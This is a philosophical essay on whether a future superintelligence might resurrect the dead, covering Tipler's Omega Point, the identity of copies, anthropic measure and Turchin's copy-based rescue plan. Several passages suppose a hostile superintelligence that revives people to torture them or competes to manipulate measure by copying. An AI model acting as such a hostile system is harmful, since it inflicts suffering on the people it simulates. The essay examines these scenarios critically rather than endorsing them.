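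### Used, neglected or switched off

In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues ask what kind of simulation we would probably be in if we were in one. Many of the candidates have purposes unrelated to the welfare of the people inside. An alien civilisation that had never met another might simulate thousands of civilisations, including ours, to estimate how common civilisations are. Other simulations might reproduce the invention of advanced AI, or serve as games. Whoever ran them would stop when they had their answer, lost interest or ran out of storage for the results. Turchin and colleagues conclude that all the most likely types except those meant to resurrect the dead are at risk of ending within a few hundred years.

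Turchin and colleagues discuss the possibility that we live in a simulation. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who suggested that people in a simulation should live as interestingly as they can so that its owners keep it running. People revived for research or amusement would be just as vulnerable. But an interesting life need not be a good one, since an audience might rather watch people live through the siege of Leningrad than through a quiet retirement.

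A superintelligence could neglect minds without any ill will. If it generated minds at random in search of one person, it would also produce the damaged minds that Turchin warns of. They would probably suffer, and the superintelligence might move on and leave them running.

Turchin also considers a hostile AI that revives people to torture them. Their inability to escape matters most here, because pain they could stop at will would be bad but not hell. Deletion would rescue them, although it would be a loss to someone in heaven.

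Some people may not want to be revived. Turchin thinks a superintelligence could solve most of their problems, such as humiliation or constant pain. In extreme cases, he suggests splitting the person in two, with one personality made from the parts that want to live and another from the parts that don't, and turning the second one off. This hardly respects the person's wish, because someone who had thought it over and decided to stay dead would be replaced by a personality made only from the parts of him that wanted to live.

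### What happens after a thousand years

Anyone who lived long enough in one of these worlds would reach the limit of human memory. Tipler's figures, 10^15 bits for about a thousand years of experience, imply that people store roughly 32,000 bits a second, day and night. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from memory experiments, that people retain only about two bits a second. At that rate, the same brain would take some 16 million years to fill.

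A mind that lives forever with a fixed amount of memory must overwrite what it has stored, and because it has only finitely many possible states, it must eventually return to one it has been in before. Forgetting postpones this repetition for an immense time, but only continually adding memory can prevent it.

Tipler says the Omega Point could store the extra memories outside the simulated brain, so that people kept their present size and shape. But he thinks people would still have to become superhuman to go on having new experiences, because humans can cope with only a limited range of surroundings and an immortal would eventually have experienced everything there is to experience in the visible universe. He therefore expects two afterlives, a human one and then an unimaginable one, and compares them to the messianic age and the world to come in medieval Jewish thought.

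Enlarging a person's mind in heaven would give them endless novelty, but they would become less and less like the person who arrived. In hell, a person with an enlarged mind could remember every century of torment and dread the next, and might also be able to suffer more.

Resurrected people who forgot things over time would gradually lose their memories of their first lives. In heaven, they would lose their memories of the people they had most wanted to meet there. In hell, forgetting would spare them from knowing how long they had been suffering, but the pain of the moment would be just as bad. They might never get used to it, and they might forget that life had ever been different.

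Tipler regards endless repetition as a horror. The philosopher John Leslie disagrees in his London Review of Books review of the book. He argues that someone who returns exactly to an earlier state can't be more bored than they were the first time. An agony does not become harmless just because an identical one came before it, and Leslie says that pleasures keep their value for the same reason. He allows that endless progress could be a lot better. On his argument, repetition would not make a heaven less good or a hell less bad, and nobody in either could discover that it was repeating.

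### Does Tipler rule out hell?

In the opening paragraph of his book, quoted in *Colonising the Galaxies*, Tipler promises that God will resurrect "every single one of us" to live forever in what is essentially the Judeo-Christian heaven. A blog post, *The resurrection of Tipler's Physics of Immortality*, reports that he explicitly rules out eternal damnation. India Environment Portal's *by god its tipler* says only that hell may not exist. York's (1995) review in *Zygon*, *Something to Offend Everyone*, lists hell, purgatory and heaven among the questions the book answers, but doesn't give the answers.

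In the book's tenth chapter, Tipler writes that "Hell may exist, but its existence is not certain." He reaches this conclusion by considering people who would go on harming others after their revival. The Omega Point would not allow this. If it judged someone irretrievably evil, it would never revive them, which is hard to reconcile with the opening paragraph. Otherwise it would try to reform them, which Tipler calls purgatory. Leslie describes it as long persuasion by loving beings who don't use force.

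Tipler analyses purgatory as a game in which the Omega Point tries to remove the evil in a person and the person tries to keep it. He takes the game to be finite, like chess, because human memory is finite. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that in a finite game of this kind, where both players can see every earlier move, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A draw would leave the evil in place, so either the Omega Point has a strategy that will reform the person whatever they do, or the person has a strategy for staying as they are.

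Nobody can calculate whether the person has a strategy for holding out against the Omega Point. Even if one exists, the person may not find it, just as a beginner can lose at noughts and crosses although correct play guarantees a draw. If the person's memory fills up first, the Omega Point can enlarge it and keep trying. But the game is then no longer finite, and Tipler admits that the person might hold out forever, which would be Hell in his theory.

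The theorem doesn't fit purgatory well. It requires both players to know everything that has happened, and only the Omega Point would. It also assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss, but Tipler argues in the same chapter that reform is in the person's own interest. He bases this on the economists' Rotten Kid Theorem. If a generous parent supports several children, even a spiteful child does best by helping the others, because harming them leaves less for the parent to share out. Tipler thinks the Omega Point could probably turn even Hitler's hatred into love this way. But the Rotten Kid Theorem only gives a hateful person a reason to behave well, which they could do for years and still hate.

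Tipler calls both purgatory and hell a "demi-heaven", because the people there would enjoy every pleasure that didn't interfere with their reform. He likens his view to that of Origen, a third-century Christian theologian who taught that the pain of hell was meant to correct sinners and that even the devil could repent. The Church condemned Origen for this after his death.

The blog post is therefore wrong to say that Tipler rules out an eternal hell. But the hell he allows for need not involve severe suffering, and anyone can leave it by repenting, so it is neither damnation nor hell in the sense of lasting, severe suffering that nobody can leave. Repenting is the only way out. Tipler's Omega Point never abandons anyone it has revived, so a person who would rather die than change could not die, and would stay in this hell unless they repented.

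### Mixed outcomes

A superintelligence might treat some people well and others badly, or treat the same person well at some times and badly at others. It might also treat copies of one person differently, as Tipler implies when he says that several simulations of a person could realise all the options at once.

How bad a mixture is depends partly on how we add it up. Suppose a superintelligence can revive up to a hundred people, who will all live equally long. A year in heaven scores 10, a year in hell scores −10, and a year that is neither good nor bad scores 0. It considers four plans:

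- **Permanent division:** ninety people live in heaven and ten in hell.
- **Taking turns:** everyone spends nine years in every ten in heaven and one in hell, with ten people in hell at any time.
- **Modest life for all:** all hundred people have lives that score 6 a year.
- **Revive only twenty:** nineteen live in heaven and one has a life that scores 0.

| Plan | Total per year | Average per person | Worst-off person, yearly average over their life |
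|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent division | 800 | 8 | −10 |
| Taking turns | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| Modest life for all | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| Revive only twenty | 190 | 9.5 | 0 |

Someone who wants the largest total can choose either permanent division or taking turns, since their totals are equal. Reviving only twenty people gives the highest average, but only because that average leaves out the eighty who stay dead. If they count as zeros, the average falls to 1.9, the lowest of the four. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will choose taking turns and put permanent division last.

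A less strict view would count everyone's happiness and suffering, not only the worst-off person's, but give suffering extra weight. Permanent division produces 900 points of happiness and 100 of suffering a year. On this view, it is worse than a modest life for all if a point of suffering counts for more than three points of happiness.

If the lives never end, totals stop being useful, because taking turns forever would produce infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer. The yearly average would still be 8. Tipler's purgatory is easier to assess when it succeeds, because a limited bad period comes before an unlimited good one, so the average over the whole life gets closer and closer to heaven's.

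Taking turns looks better than permanent division because the people who suffer are also the people who benefit. This assumes that nine good years can make up for a bad one. Someone who cares most about the worst year, rather than the worst life, will find both plans equally bad. The assumption is also weaker if the superintelligence wipes people's memories whenever they change places. On Parfit's view of survival, the woman in hell would then be only weakly connected to the woman who enjoyed heaven before her. So taking turns would be much closer to sending ten people to hell to benefit the other ninety.

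## What if copies of one person are treated differently?

Tipler suggested that several simulations of one person could live out all the options at once, but he was considering only pleasant futures. A superintelligence that can run a person twice can also put one copy in heaven and the other in hell.

Suppose a superintelligence has a complete scan of the brain of a dead woman called Ruth, and starts two simulations from it at the same moment. One copy wakes in a garden and the other in a fire. Both remember Ruth's childhood and her last illness, and both believe they are Ruth. If Ruth had known about this before she died, what should she have hoped for or feared?

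### Which copy is Ruth?

Suppose one copy of Ruth is enjoying the sun in a garden while another is in agony in a fire. Ruth can't be both women, because that would make them the same person, yet neither knows what the other is feeling. Tipler couldn't call them the same person either, since their mind programs begin to differ as soon as they open their eyes.

Bernard Williams's argument about the two Guy Fawkeses implies that neither woman is Ruth, and that the woman in the garden wouldn't have been Ruth even if she had been the only copy. Ruth would then have no reason to fear the fire or look forward to the garden for her own sake. The argument assumes that whether a later person is Ruth depends only on Ruth and that person, not on whether anyone else exists.

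Robert Nozick rejected this principle in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In his example, the Nazis drive the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, into exile. Three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, hear that the rest are dead and carry on meeting. They seem to be the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine others have been meeting in America, so the American group is the Vienna Circle and theirs is only an offshoot. Nozick thought that personal identity works the same way. A later person is Ruth if they developed out of her, are close enough to her, and are closer to her than anyone else is. He called this person her closest continuer.

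Ruth's two copies tie as her closest continuer, so on Nozick's theory neither is Ruth. A more accurate copy could break the tie. If a kind superintelligence had only Ruth's letters to work from and a hostile one had the scan, the hostile one's copy would be her closest continuer, so Ruth herself would be in hell.

Suppose a superintelligence plans to revive Ruth once, in the fire, and she is terrified. It then announces that it will burn two identical copies of her instead. On Nozick's theory neither copy will be Ruth, because they tie as her closest continuer, so apparently she no longer has reason to fear for herself. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure, and it is just as hard to see why burning two copies would be better for Ruth than burning one. Nozick could reply that Ruth should care about the copies even though they aren't her, but that would concede Parfit's point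 that identity isn't what matters.

David Lewis tried to avoid this concession. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he argued that there had been two people all along. He thought of a person as a whole life made up of stages, and two lives can share stages, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two women shared Ruth's body until she died, and then one went to the garden and the other to the fire. Before her death we would have counted them as one person, as we would count one road on the shared stretch. The drawback of this view is that the number of brides at Ruth's wedding depends on how many copies a machine makes centuries later, so a thousand copies would mean there had been a thousand brides.

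Parfit objected that the two women couldn't each hope for something different, since they shared every thought until the split. Lewis accepted this in a later postscript. He said that when Ruth thinks "let me survive", she can only mean "let us survive", which he took as a wish that at least one of them survives. One survivor may be enough when the danger is death, but this is much less comforting when the danger is hell, because Ruth presumably also wishes that neither of them should burn, and the superintelligence grants only her first wish.

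Parfit himself holds that Ruth's relation to each copy contains what matters in survival. She therefore has as much reason to dread the fire, and to look forward to the garden, as if each were her only future. These feelings shouldn't cancel out, because neither copy will have a life that is half good and half bad.

### What should Ruth expect?

Even someone who agrees with Parfit may want to know what Ruth should expect to see when she wakes. Those who think this question has an answer call each copy's weight in that answer its *measure*. If the copy in the garden has three times the measure of the copy in the fire, Ruth should be 75% confident of waking in the garden. Turchin admits in *You Only Live Twice* that measure is poorly defined, and writers disagree about how to calculate it.

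The simplest method is to count copies. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin imagines a hundred copies of someone, each in a box. The boxes look identical from the inside, but ninety-nine are red on the outside and one is green. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Turchin takes from Bostrom, each copy should reason as if it were picked at random from the hundred, and so be 99% confident that its box is red. This is good betting advice, because if every copy bets on red, ninety-nine of them win.

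Before she dies, however, there is only one Ruth. She knows where she is, and she may also know exactly what the superintelligence will do. Turchin extends the rule to her by assuming that she should divide her expectations among her future copies in proportion to their number. If the copies woke with their eyes shut, they could sensibly ask which copy they were, but it is less clear that Ruth is uncertain about anything.

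Counting copies also makes it suspiciously easy to change what someone should expect. Turchin refers to a puzzle by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which someone buys a lottery ticket and arranges to be copied many times if it wins, with the copies later merging back into one rich person. By counting copies, this person could expect to win, even though the odds of the draw haven't changed.

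Turchin and colleagues use another of Yudkowsky's inventions, the Ebborians, to argue for weighting copies by energy. Ebborians are flat minds with a little thickness, so someone could slice one lengthwise into two thinner minds that think the same thoughts. An engineer could in theory do the same to an ordinary computer by splitting every electric charge in two. They argue that the number of copies in a thick computer would therefore depend on where we imagined the cuts, and conclude that measure is proportional to the energy used in the computation. If a billion simulations of a mind each used a millionth of the energy of the original brain, together they would have a thousand times the brain's measure.

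Under this rule, if the computation that produced the fire used 999 times as much energy as the one that produced the garden, Ruth should be 99.9% sure of waking in the fire, even though there was only one copy of her in each. Turchin and colleagues note that an AI could deliberately use extra energy to gain control over most observers. The rule was supposed to stop anyone from manipulating measure by slicing computers, but it lets them manipulate it by using more energy.

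A third possibility is that Ruth's question has no answer. Turchin acknowledges that many scientists reject this kind of reasoning, and mentions Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory as an alternative, a method for choosing the decision with the best results without calculating the probability of being a particular copy. Parfit's view also suggests that the question has no answer, because once Ruth knows that one woman will wake in the garden and another in the fire, and that she is fully connected to both, she has nothing left to find out.

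This matters if the superintelligence offers Ruth a choice. Suppose it could create one successor and toss a coin to decide between the garden and the fire, or create two and put one in each. If Ruth counts copies, her chance of the garden is 50% either way. But the coin toss leaves a 50% chance that no one ends up in the fire, while creating two successors guarantees that one does. Ruth would be right to notice this difference, which doesn't show up in her own odds.

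### Running the same experience twice

The copies discussed so far have had different experiences. A superintelligence might also run the same simulated hell on two machines, with the same person having the same thoughts in the same order. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there would then be two experiences, a view he calls Duplication, or only one, which he calls Unification. He leaves open whether there would be one person or two.

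Tipler's principle that indistinguishable things are identical seems to imply Unification. If he is right, a superintelligence that ran the same hell a thousand times would be no crueller than one that ran it once.

Bostrom argues for Duplication. Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so added pain can't be a reason against making it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain existed somewhere else in the same state. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the evidence suggests. Random processes would then produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere, whatever we did, so under Unification nobody could cause pain that wouldn't have existed anyway.

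He also argues that Unification would undermine science. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1. We trust our own reading because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers will see 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, there are as many experiences of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7, so our reading is no evidence of the true temperature.

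Bostrom adds that, if Unification is true, your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred anywhere before, and stop at 10:34, when it enters one that has. I think these arguments are strong, although Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find another way around them. The only defender he found in print was Arnold Zuboff, who believed that there is only one person in all conscious life.

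To work out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone draws an imaginary line along the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. They then slide a thin insulator into each wire along the line and pull the two halves of the computer apart. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulator goes in, because only then could one half produce a different result from the other if it received a different input.

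This answers part of the argument for weighting copies by energy. Turchin and colleagues worried that the number of minds in a computer depends on how we imagine cutting it up, but on Bostrom's account only real insulation between circuits affects the number. He also says that the strength of the current plays no part in the computation, which suggests that a simulated hell run at twice the power would contain no more suffering.

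Bostrom argues, however, that two complete computers running in step produce two experiences. A superintelligence that ran a second computer in parallel, in case the first broke down, would therefore double the suffering in its hell without meaning to. In his view, a single computer with two of every component would still produce only one experience if it joined their signals again after each step, because no single component does enough to be conscious.

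Bostrom also suggests that the number of experiences need not be a whole number. He considers a computer with unreliable parts that, by luck, runs a conscious program without a mistake. He doubts that consciousness suddenly disappears at some level of reliability, so he proposes that the quantity of experience falls gradually as the parts become less reliable. A machine could then produce 0.85 of a mind. If that mind were in pain, the pain would feel just as bad to it, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. This is harder to accept than Duplication. Bostrom mentions the alternative that in such cases it is indeterminate whether the program has run.

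Some people accept that there are two experiences but doubt that two matter twice as much as one. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks us to imagine that we live in a simulation with a hundred identical copies, whose owners are running out of money. They can shut down ninety-nine copies and keep one running, or take a gamble that has a 1% chance of saving all hundred and otherwise loses them all. On average, one copy survives either way. Dai prefers to keep one for certain, and guesses that most people would too. He concludes that extra identical copies add little value, but admits that he doesn't know how to fit this into a general theory.

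One reader replied that our intuitions evolved in a world where nobody could copy people, so we shouldn't trust them much on this question. The reader also asked what we would choose if somebody else was certain to keep another fifty copies running, since the choice between the two options then seems less important. Another reader agreed with Dai that fifty synchronised copies of a tortured mind were no worse than one.

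Dai's example is about keeping a world going, and people may value that as they value the survival of a book, for which one copy is nearly as good as a hundred. Pain is different, because if a superintelligence were already running one hell, most of us would still care if it started ninety-nine more, even if all of them were identical.

### Rescue by copying

Turchin thinks copying could also save people from hell. If a hostile superintelligence were torturing a simulated man in a part of reality we can't reach or even send a signal to, benevolent superintelligences elsewhere couldn't switch off its machine, but they could make copies of the man and relieve the copies' suffering. They wouldn't know who was being tortured, so they would have to do this for every possible mind, generating minds at random and sharing the work among themselves.

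In the version that Turchin first posted online in 2018, the benevolent side copies the man at a moment when he is suffering. If it makes 999 copies, there are a thousand minds in exactly the same state, and none of them can tell whether it is the one in hell. In the next moment, 999 start to feel better, so by counting copies the man has a 999 in 1,000 chance of relief. The benevolent side eases the pain in stages, so that each moment is similar enough to the last to count as its continuation, and then gives each copy a long and happy life. Meanwhile, the hostile superintelligence creates another moment of torture, and the benevolent side copies that as well.

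But the first man is still in hell, and his next moment is exactly as bad as it would have been, because nothing that happened elsewhere affected the machine he runs on. If every run counts, as Bostrom argues, there are also a thousand moments of agony instead of one. Suppose each moment lasts a second and the benevolent side responds to every second of a year in hell. It would create about 31.5 billion suffering minds and add 999 years of agony to the one year it was trying to relieve.

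Unification, the view that identical runs make only one experience, wouldn't make the plan work. The copies would add no agony, but the 999 relieved minds would also count as one for as long as they stayed identical. The man would then have one bad continuation and one good one, so his expectation of relief would be only one in two.

A reader of Turchin's post compared the plan to that of a person who decides to have children, abuse them while they are small and then stop. This parent reasons that other parents in an infinite universe are already abusing identical children and won't stop, so having more who will be spared later gives every such child some hope that the abuse will end. The reader saw no reason to accept from a computer an excuse that nobody would accept from a parent.

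Turchin had argued that a tenth of a second of intense pain is bearable because it is so brief. On that view, it may be less bad for billions of people to suffer for an instant and then go to paradise than for one person to suffer for a year. But he agreed that the objection was a real problem and changed the plan. The benevolent side now creates only the moment after the man's suffering, when he remembers the pain but no longer feels it. In Turchin's example, a woman is dying of cancer at midnight, and one second later a thousand copies of her learn that they are cured. If copies are as good as originals, he says, she can be almost certain that she will be one of them.

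The revised plan creates no new agony, but it is harder to call a rescue. Turchin told the reader it would be like having healthy children and telling them their lives used to be very bad. He admitted that lying to children might seem wrong, and compared the effect to the relief of waking from a nightmare. But nobody has rescued those children, because they were never in danger, and the children who were abused are no better off.

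On the earlier scores of −10 for a year in hell and 10 for a year in heaven, the man in hell scores −10 both before and after the rescue. The total rises by 9,990 because there are 999 new people in heaven, and it would rise just as much if they were strangers with no memory of hell. Turchin himself lists creating happier people from scratch among the things that the plan would leave fewer resources for. The false memories change only what the man should expect, and they change that only if he should set his expectations by counting copies.

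It also depends on whether the new minds continue the man's life at all. Turchin requires only that they seem to remember his last moment, not that this moment caused the memory. He argues that anyone who rejects this view of identity needn't worry about hell either, since a hostile superintelligence couldn't bring them back. But someone could take Parfit's earlier position that survival needs a reliable cause. A mind that a hostile superintelligence ran from a scanned brain would meet this condition, and would keep meeting it from one moment of torture to the next, but the minds that Turchin's plan creates at random would not. On that view, a hostile superintelligence could trap people in hell, and Turchin's plan couldn't rescue them.

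The man in hell might become sceptical too. Suppose he understands the plan and expects a 999 in 1,000 chance of relief at each step. If he is still in hell after ten steps, he will calculate that the odds against this were 10^30 to one, and he could reasonably conclude that the theory was wrong. Yet the plan guarantees that somebody will be in his position, because it leaves the hostile superintelligence's machine running.

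Turchin also suggests that the benevolent side could save computing power by making only one relieved copy at each step. The man's chance of remaining in hell halves each time, so after ten steps it is 1 in 1,024. But by then there are eleven minds, ten relieved and one in hell, so counting them gives a chance of 1 in 11. The two answers differ by a factor of 93, and we can't tell which to use from the instruction to count copies.

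Merging the relieved minds would also save computing power. Turchin admits that the plan would then resemble Yudkowsky's lottery and need the same "anthropic magic" to work. One reader thought that if hostile superintelligences were common, the benevolent side might have to fuse everyone it saved into a single blissful state. Turchin replied that this would be close to death. Another reader pointed out that computing power used to relieve copies couldn't also be used to extend people's lives.

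Turchin thinks that someone in agony, even after allowing for their uncertainty about the philosophy, would give the plan a 10% to 50% chance of working, and he notes that many cancer treatments do worse. But doctors can test a cancer treatment by counting how many patients recover. Nobody could test Turchin's plan this way, because even if it worked, the hostile superintelligence would still have its victim and no one could observe that anyone had escaped.

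Turchin has another version that avoids some of these problems. The benevolent side copies people just before their suffering starts and puts the copies in paradise, so that people should expect never to enter hell. This doesn't help anyone who has been in hell for some time, because their previous moment was hellish too. The original also still suffers.

### When the hostile side copies too

If copying changes what people should expect, hostile superintelligences can use it as well. They could copy people in paradise and torture the copies. Someone with *b* continuations in heaven and *h* in hell should expect hell with probability

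*h* / (*h* + *b*)

so each side would try to make more copies than the other. If measure depends on energy, they would compete to use more of that instead.

Turchin expects the benevolent side to win. He thinks hostile superintelligences may be unable to cooperate, since they could be hostile for different reasons, or may have only a millionth of the other side's resources. If both sides spread their copies evenly over the same people, a millionfold advantage for the benevolent side would reduce the expectation of ending up in hell to about one in a million.

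He also sees that a weaker, hostile superintelligence could get round this by picking one person at random and spending everything it had on torturing copies of them. The benevolent side wouldn't know whom it had picked and would have to protect everyone. Suppose the benevolent side has a million times the resources, but divides them equally among the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. It can then spend only a hundred-thousandth as much on the chosen person as the hostile side does, so that person should expect hell with about 99.999% probability. Protecting every possible person, as Turchin proposes, would spread its resources far more thinly. He says the benevolent side may have an answer, but he doesn't offer one.

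The evidence for a millionfold advantage is also thin. Turchin argues that hostile superintelligences can't dominate the universe, because we are probably typical observers and we aren't in hell. If 99% of observers were in hell, we would be surprisingly lucky not to be there. But he concedes that this doesn't rule out half of observers being there. The two sides would then be evenly matched, and the man in the fire could expect the hostile side to take him back as often as the benevolent side relieved him.

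Turchin estimates that even winning the contest would consume almost all the resources of the observable universe, which might prevent alien civilisations from ever existing. He also warns that because the project deals so closely with suffering minds, a mistake could create the kind of hells it was meant to empty. He therefore advises against instructing an AI to carry out the plan, and would leave the decision to a superintelligence that had already proved benevolent.

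## Who might be left out?

A superintelligence might never bring some people back. A shepherd who died in the twelfth century, for example, might stay dead because no trace of his mind survives, or because there isn't enough computing power for everyone. The superintelligence might have enough power but prefer to use it for somebody new. Or it might know exactly who he was and decide that he didn't deserve another life. It could later reverse a decision to leave him out, but it couldn't bring him back if the information about his mind were lost.

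### When the information is gone

Doctors call people dead when they can do no more for them, so the definition shifts as medicine improves. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a stricter standard, which Ralph Merkle proposed in 1992. By this standard, a person is permanently dead once the information that made up their personality can't be recovered. The shepherd probably reached that point when his brain had decayed and the last people who knew him had died. In his simulation of history, Turchin would either generate such people at random or replace them with non-player characters, which are controlled by the program, as in a video game. A character that replaced the shepherd would still take his sheep to market, but it wouldn't be conscious.

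Paul Almond's quantum generator of random minds could in theory reach people like him, if every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality.

Turchin illustrates the problem with this by supposing that only a person's name matters. Bob's friend John Smith has died, and Bob remembers only that his surname began with S. Bob would be happy with any John S., but John would count it as survival only if a John Smith woke up. Bob runs the generator and gets "jYY2№@11". Turchin estimates that less than 10^-30 of the branches get John Smith.

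The method doesn't help Bob, who is waiting for his friend and meets a random mind instead. It could also be terrible for John, because near misses such as Smiht and Misth far outnumber Smith. A mind of 10^15 bits has 10^15 neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and about 5 × 10^29 that differ in two. One or two wrong bits would hardly be noticeable, but the number of variants grows with the number of errors. For every accurate John, the generator would create vast numbers of badly flawed ones. Turchin thinks suffering would be the most likely result for anyone revived this way.

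He proposes several fixes. The generator could choose only among workable human minds, which in the example means real names. It then produces Maria Stuart, and the share of John Smiths rises to 10^-10. Bob can then add what he knows. If he is sure the surname was either Smith or Simpson, he needs only one toss of a quantum coin. It comes up Simpson, so Bob gets someone much like his friend, though he knows it may be the wrong man. John Smith wakes up in the half of the branches where the coin fell the other way.

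To make up for the missing half, Turchin brings in another universe, exactly like Bob's except that the dead friend really was John Simpson. The Bob who lives there has the same hazy memory and tosses the same coin. In terms of measure, the weight given to each class of copies, the results are:

| Universe | Friend who died | Smith revived | Simpson revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | John Smith (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
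| The other Bob's | John Simpson (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Across the two universes, each man gets back everything he lost. The two Bobs can't communicate, but they think alike. If one runs the generator, he can expect the other to run it too and to take good care of whoever appears. Some Bobs might create nobody and leave the work to the others. Turchin suggests that those with more resources could make extra minds to compensate.

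The number of resurrected friends with each surname matches the number who died only if the coin's odds match the facts. Suppose that in ten universes where Bob has this hazy memory, the friend was Smith in nine and Simpson in one. Ten fair coins would produce about five resurrected Smiths for the nine who died, and about five Simpsons for the one who died. Bob can't set the right odds because he can't inspect the other universes. A surname is also very little information to fill in. If gigabytes of information about John were missing, Turchin estimates that something like 10^(10^9) generators would have to run.

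Turchin first published the scheme in a forum post, *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausual cooperation*. A commenter called MakoYass objected that people's traits come from the lives they have led, so a program can't pick each trait separately. Most of the results would be people who could never have lived, with skills they had never practised and personalities that didn't fit their experiences. Turchin proposed moving the randomness to the start of the life. The superintelligence would toss the coin for John's surname and then simulate his whole life under that name. That would produce a coherent John, but somebody would have to live through his life again, and MakoYass pointed out that most lives in history were fairly miserable.

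If there is only one universe, Bob gets an imperfect copy of John Smith, who is not himself brought back. Even if there are many, the John Smith who wakes up elsewhere has no causal link to the one who died here, so anyone who thinks survival requires such a link will still count John as lost. If Bob's memories were the only record of John and were all used to make John Simpson, nobody would notice the mistake, because nothing would be left to show that he was the wrong man.

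### When there isn't room for everyone

In a 1755 essay, David Hume asked how, on the religious view, an infinite number of dead people would be housed. Tipler quotes the essay along with Hume's 1776 conversation with the biographer James Boswell. Hume told Boswell that if anyone was immortal, everyone must be, including the many who die in infancy, before they can reason, and a porter who is drunk on gin by ten o'clock. "The trash of every age must be preserved", he said, and holding it all would require new universes.

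Tipler accepts that everyone must be included and argues that there will be enough computing capacity to do it. In his collapsing universe, that capacity grows without limit, and he calculates that life could permanently save a constant percentage of all the information it processes. The capacity needed to simulate a being rises exponentially with the being's complexity, but the Omega Point can wait until it has enough, and the dead won't notice the delay.

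If new people keep dying, the Omega Point might never finish reviving the dead. Tipler answers this with a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, takes two years to write up the first two days of his life, and at that rate he falls further behind the longer he lives. But if he lives forever, he will write up the hundredth day in the hundredth year, and so on, so he eventually reaches every day. Likewise, the queue of the dead could keep growing even though everyone in it would eventually be revived. Tipler adds the condition that only finitely many different beings could exist at any given time. Oppy, who doubts that brain states alone determine what someone is thinking, suggests that there may be infinitely many.

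Tipler's reply fails if the computing ever stops. Shandy takes a year to write about each day, so after fifty years he has covered fifty days. Whenever he dies, he leaves about 364 of every 365 days unwritten. Tipler says in a note that his argument depends crucially on life processing an infinite amount of information before the end.

A superintelligence might still include Hume's porter, because about a hundred billion people have died so far, and on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer could easily simulate them all. But a finite universe couldn't include every possible person or keep anyone alive forever, and giving some of the dead more time would leave less for others. With 10^17 years of simulated life to allocate, a superintelligence could give a million years to each of a hundred billion people, or ten million years to each of a tenth of them. If it chose the second option and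 shared Hume's opinion of porters, it would leave them out.

Extra computing doesn't help with infants, because a baby who died at a week old had almost no memories or character to continue. A superintelligence with the baby's DNA could make a fairly close copy, since there would be little to get wrong, but it would then have to bring the child up. Nearly everything about the adult she became would come from her second life, and on Parfit's view she would be only faintly connected to the baby who died.

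### When new people would be a better use of the room

A superintelligence with room for the shepherd might still not want to revive him. Almond (2006), in *Indirect Mind Uploading*, warns that people who record their lives for a future AI still depend on somebody wanting to take the trouble to recreate them. Oppy finds it hard to see why the owners of the computers would want to. Even a superintelligence that wanted its computers full of happy people might not choose the dead. They would arrive with the habits and griefs of a vanished world and need long, resource-intensive rehabilitation, while new people could be healthy and at home from the start. If reviving the shepherd takes as many resources as creating three equally happy new people, someone who cares only about total happiness will create the three. A commenter on Turchin's forum post said he would rather let the dead lie and make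 new, better people with a fraction of the resources.

One of Turchin's two answers is that we don't treat the sick this way. We care for people who are disabled or dying, even though it would be much cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children.

This shows that most of us reject the utilitarian sum when living people are at stake. But a patient already exists and will lose something if the money goes elsewhere, and it isn't obvious that the dead can lose anything. The comparison works best for a woman whose preserved brain is in storage, since she is rather like a patient in a long coma. It hardly fits the shepherd. If the superintelligence made up nearly everything about him, it would be creating a new person anyway, with memories of hunger and of a family that might never have existed. Turchin comes close to conceding this in the comments on his post, where he says creating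 new people, reviving past ones and giving life to all possible minds would be approximately the same action.

Turchin's other answer starts from love and duty. Suppose a superintelligence revives a woman called Anna because her daughter misses her. Anna will be lonely without her own parents, and he thinks she will have the same duty to them that her daughter had to her. Once they are back, they will want their own parents back, and so on. He concludes by induction that everyone who ever lived should return, and "maybe even animals".

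The chain would spread quickly. Anna has two parents and four grandparents, and thirty generations back, in about the shepherd's time, her family tree has more than a billion places. Fewer people than that were alive then, so many of her ancestors must fill several places each. If the shepherd left descendants in her part of the world, he is probably one of those ancestors. The chain also runs from parents to their children, including those who left no descendants. A great-aunt who died childless comes back because her parents want her, as do Hume's infants because their mothers want them.

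If the dead are brought back only when someone wants them back, however, some would be left out. A man whose father beat him may not want his father back, and nobody may miss a foundling who died alone. Turchin could say that we have a duty to our parents whether or not we like them, but then he would have to explain what the beaten man owes his father. In the forum comments, he suggests that the dead lived and died for us and made our technology possible. That could be a reason to bring back the father if he did useful work, such as mending roads, but it wouldn't apply to someone who died as a baby.

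A superintelligence could also break the chain deliberately by giving Anna a non-player character that looked and talked like her mother. Anna would stop being lonely and wouldn't ask for her real mother, so her mother and everyone her mother would have asked for would stay dead. Turchin would use stand-ins for people who refuse revival. But Anna wants her real mother, so she would be as deceived as the widow who met a false husband in heaven. The deception might not save much either, because a stand-in good enough to fool a daughter for centuries might need a mind of its own. It would then believe that it had once had a mother, and might ask for her too.

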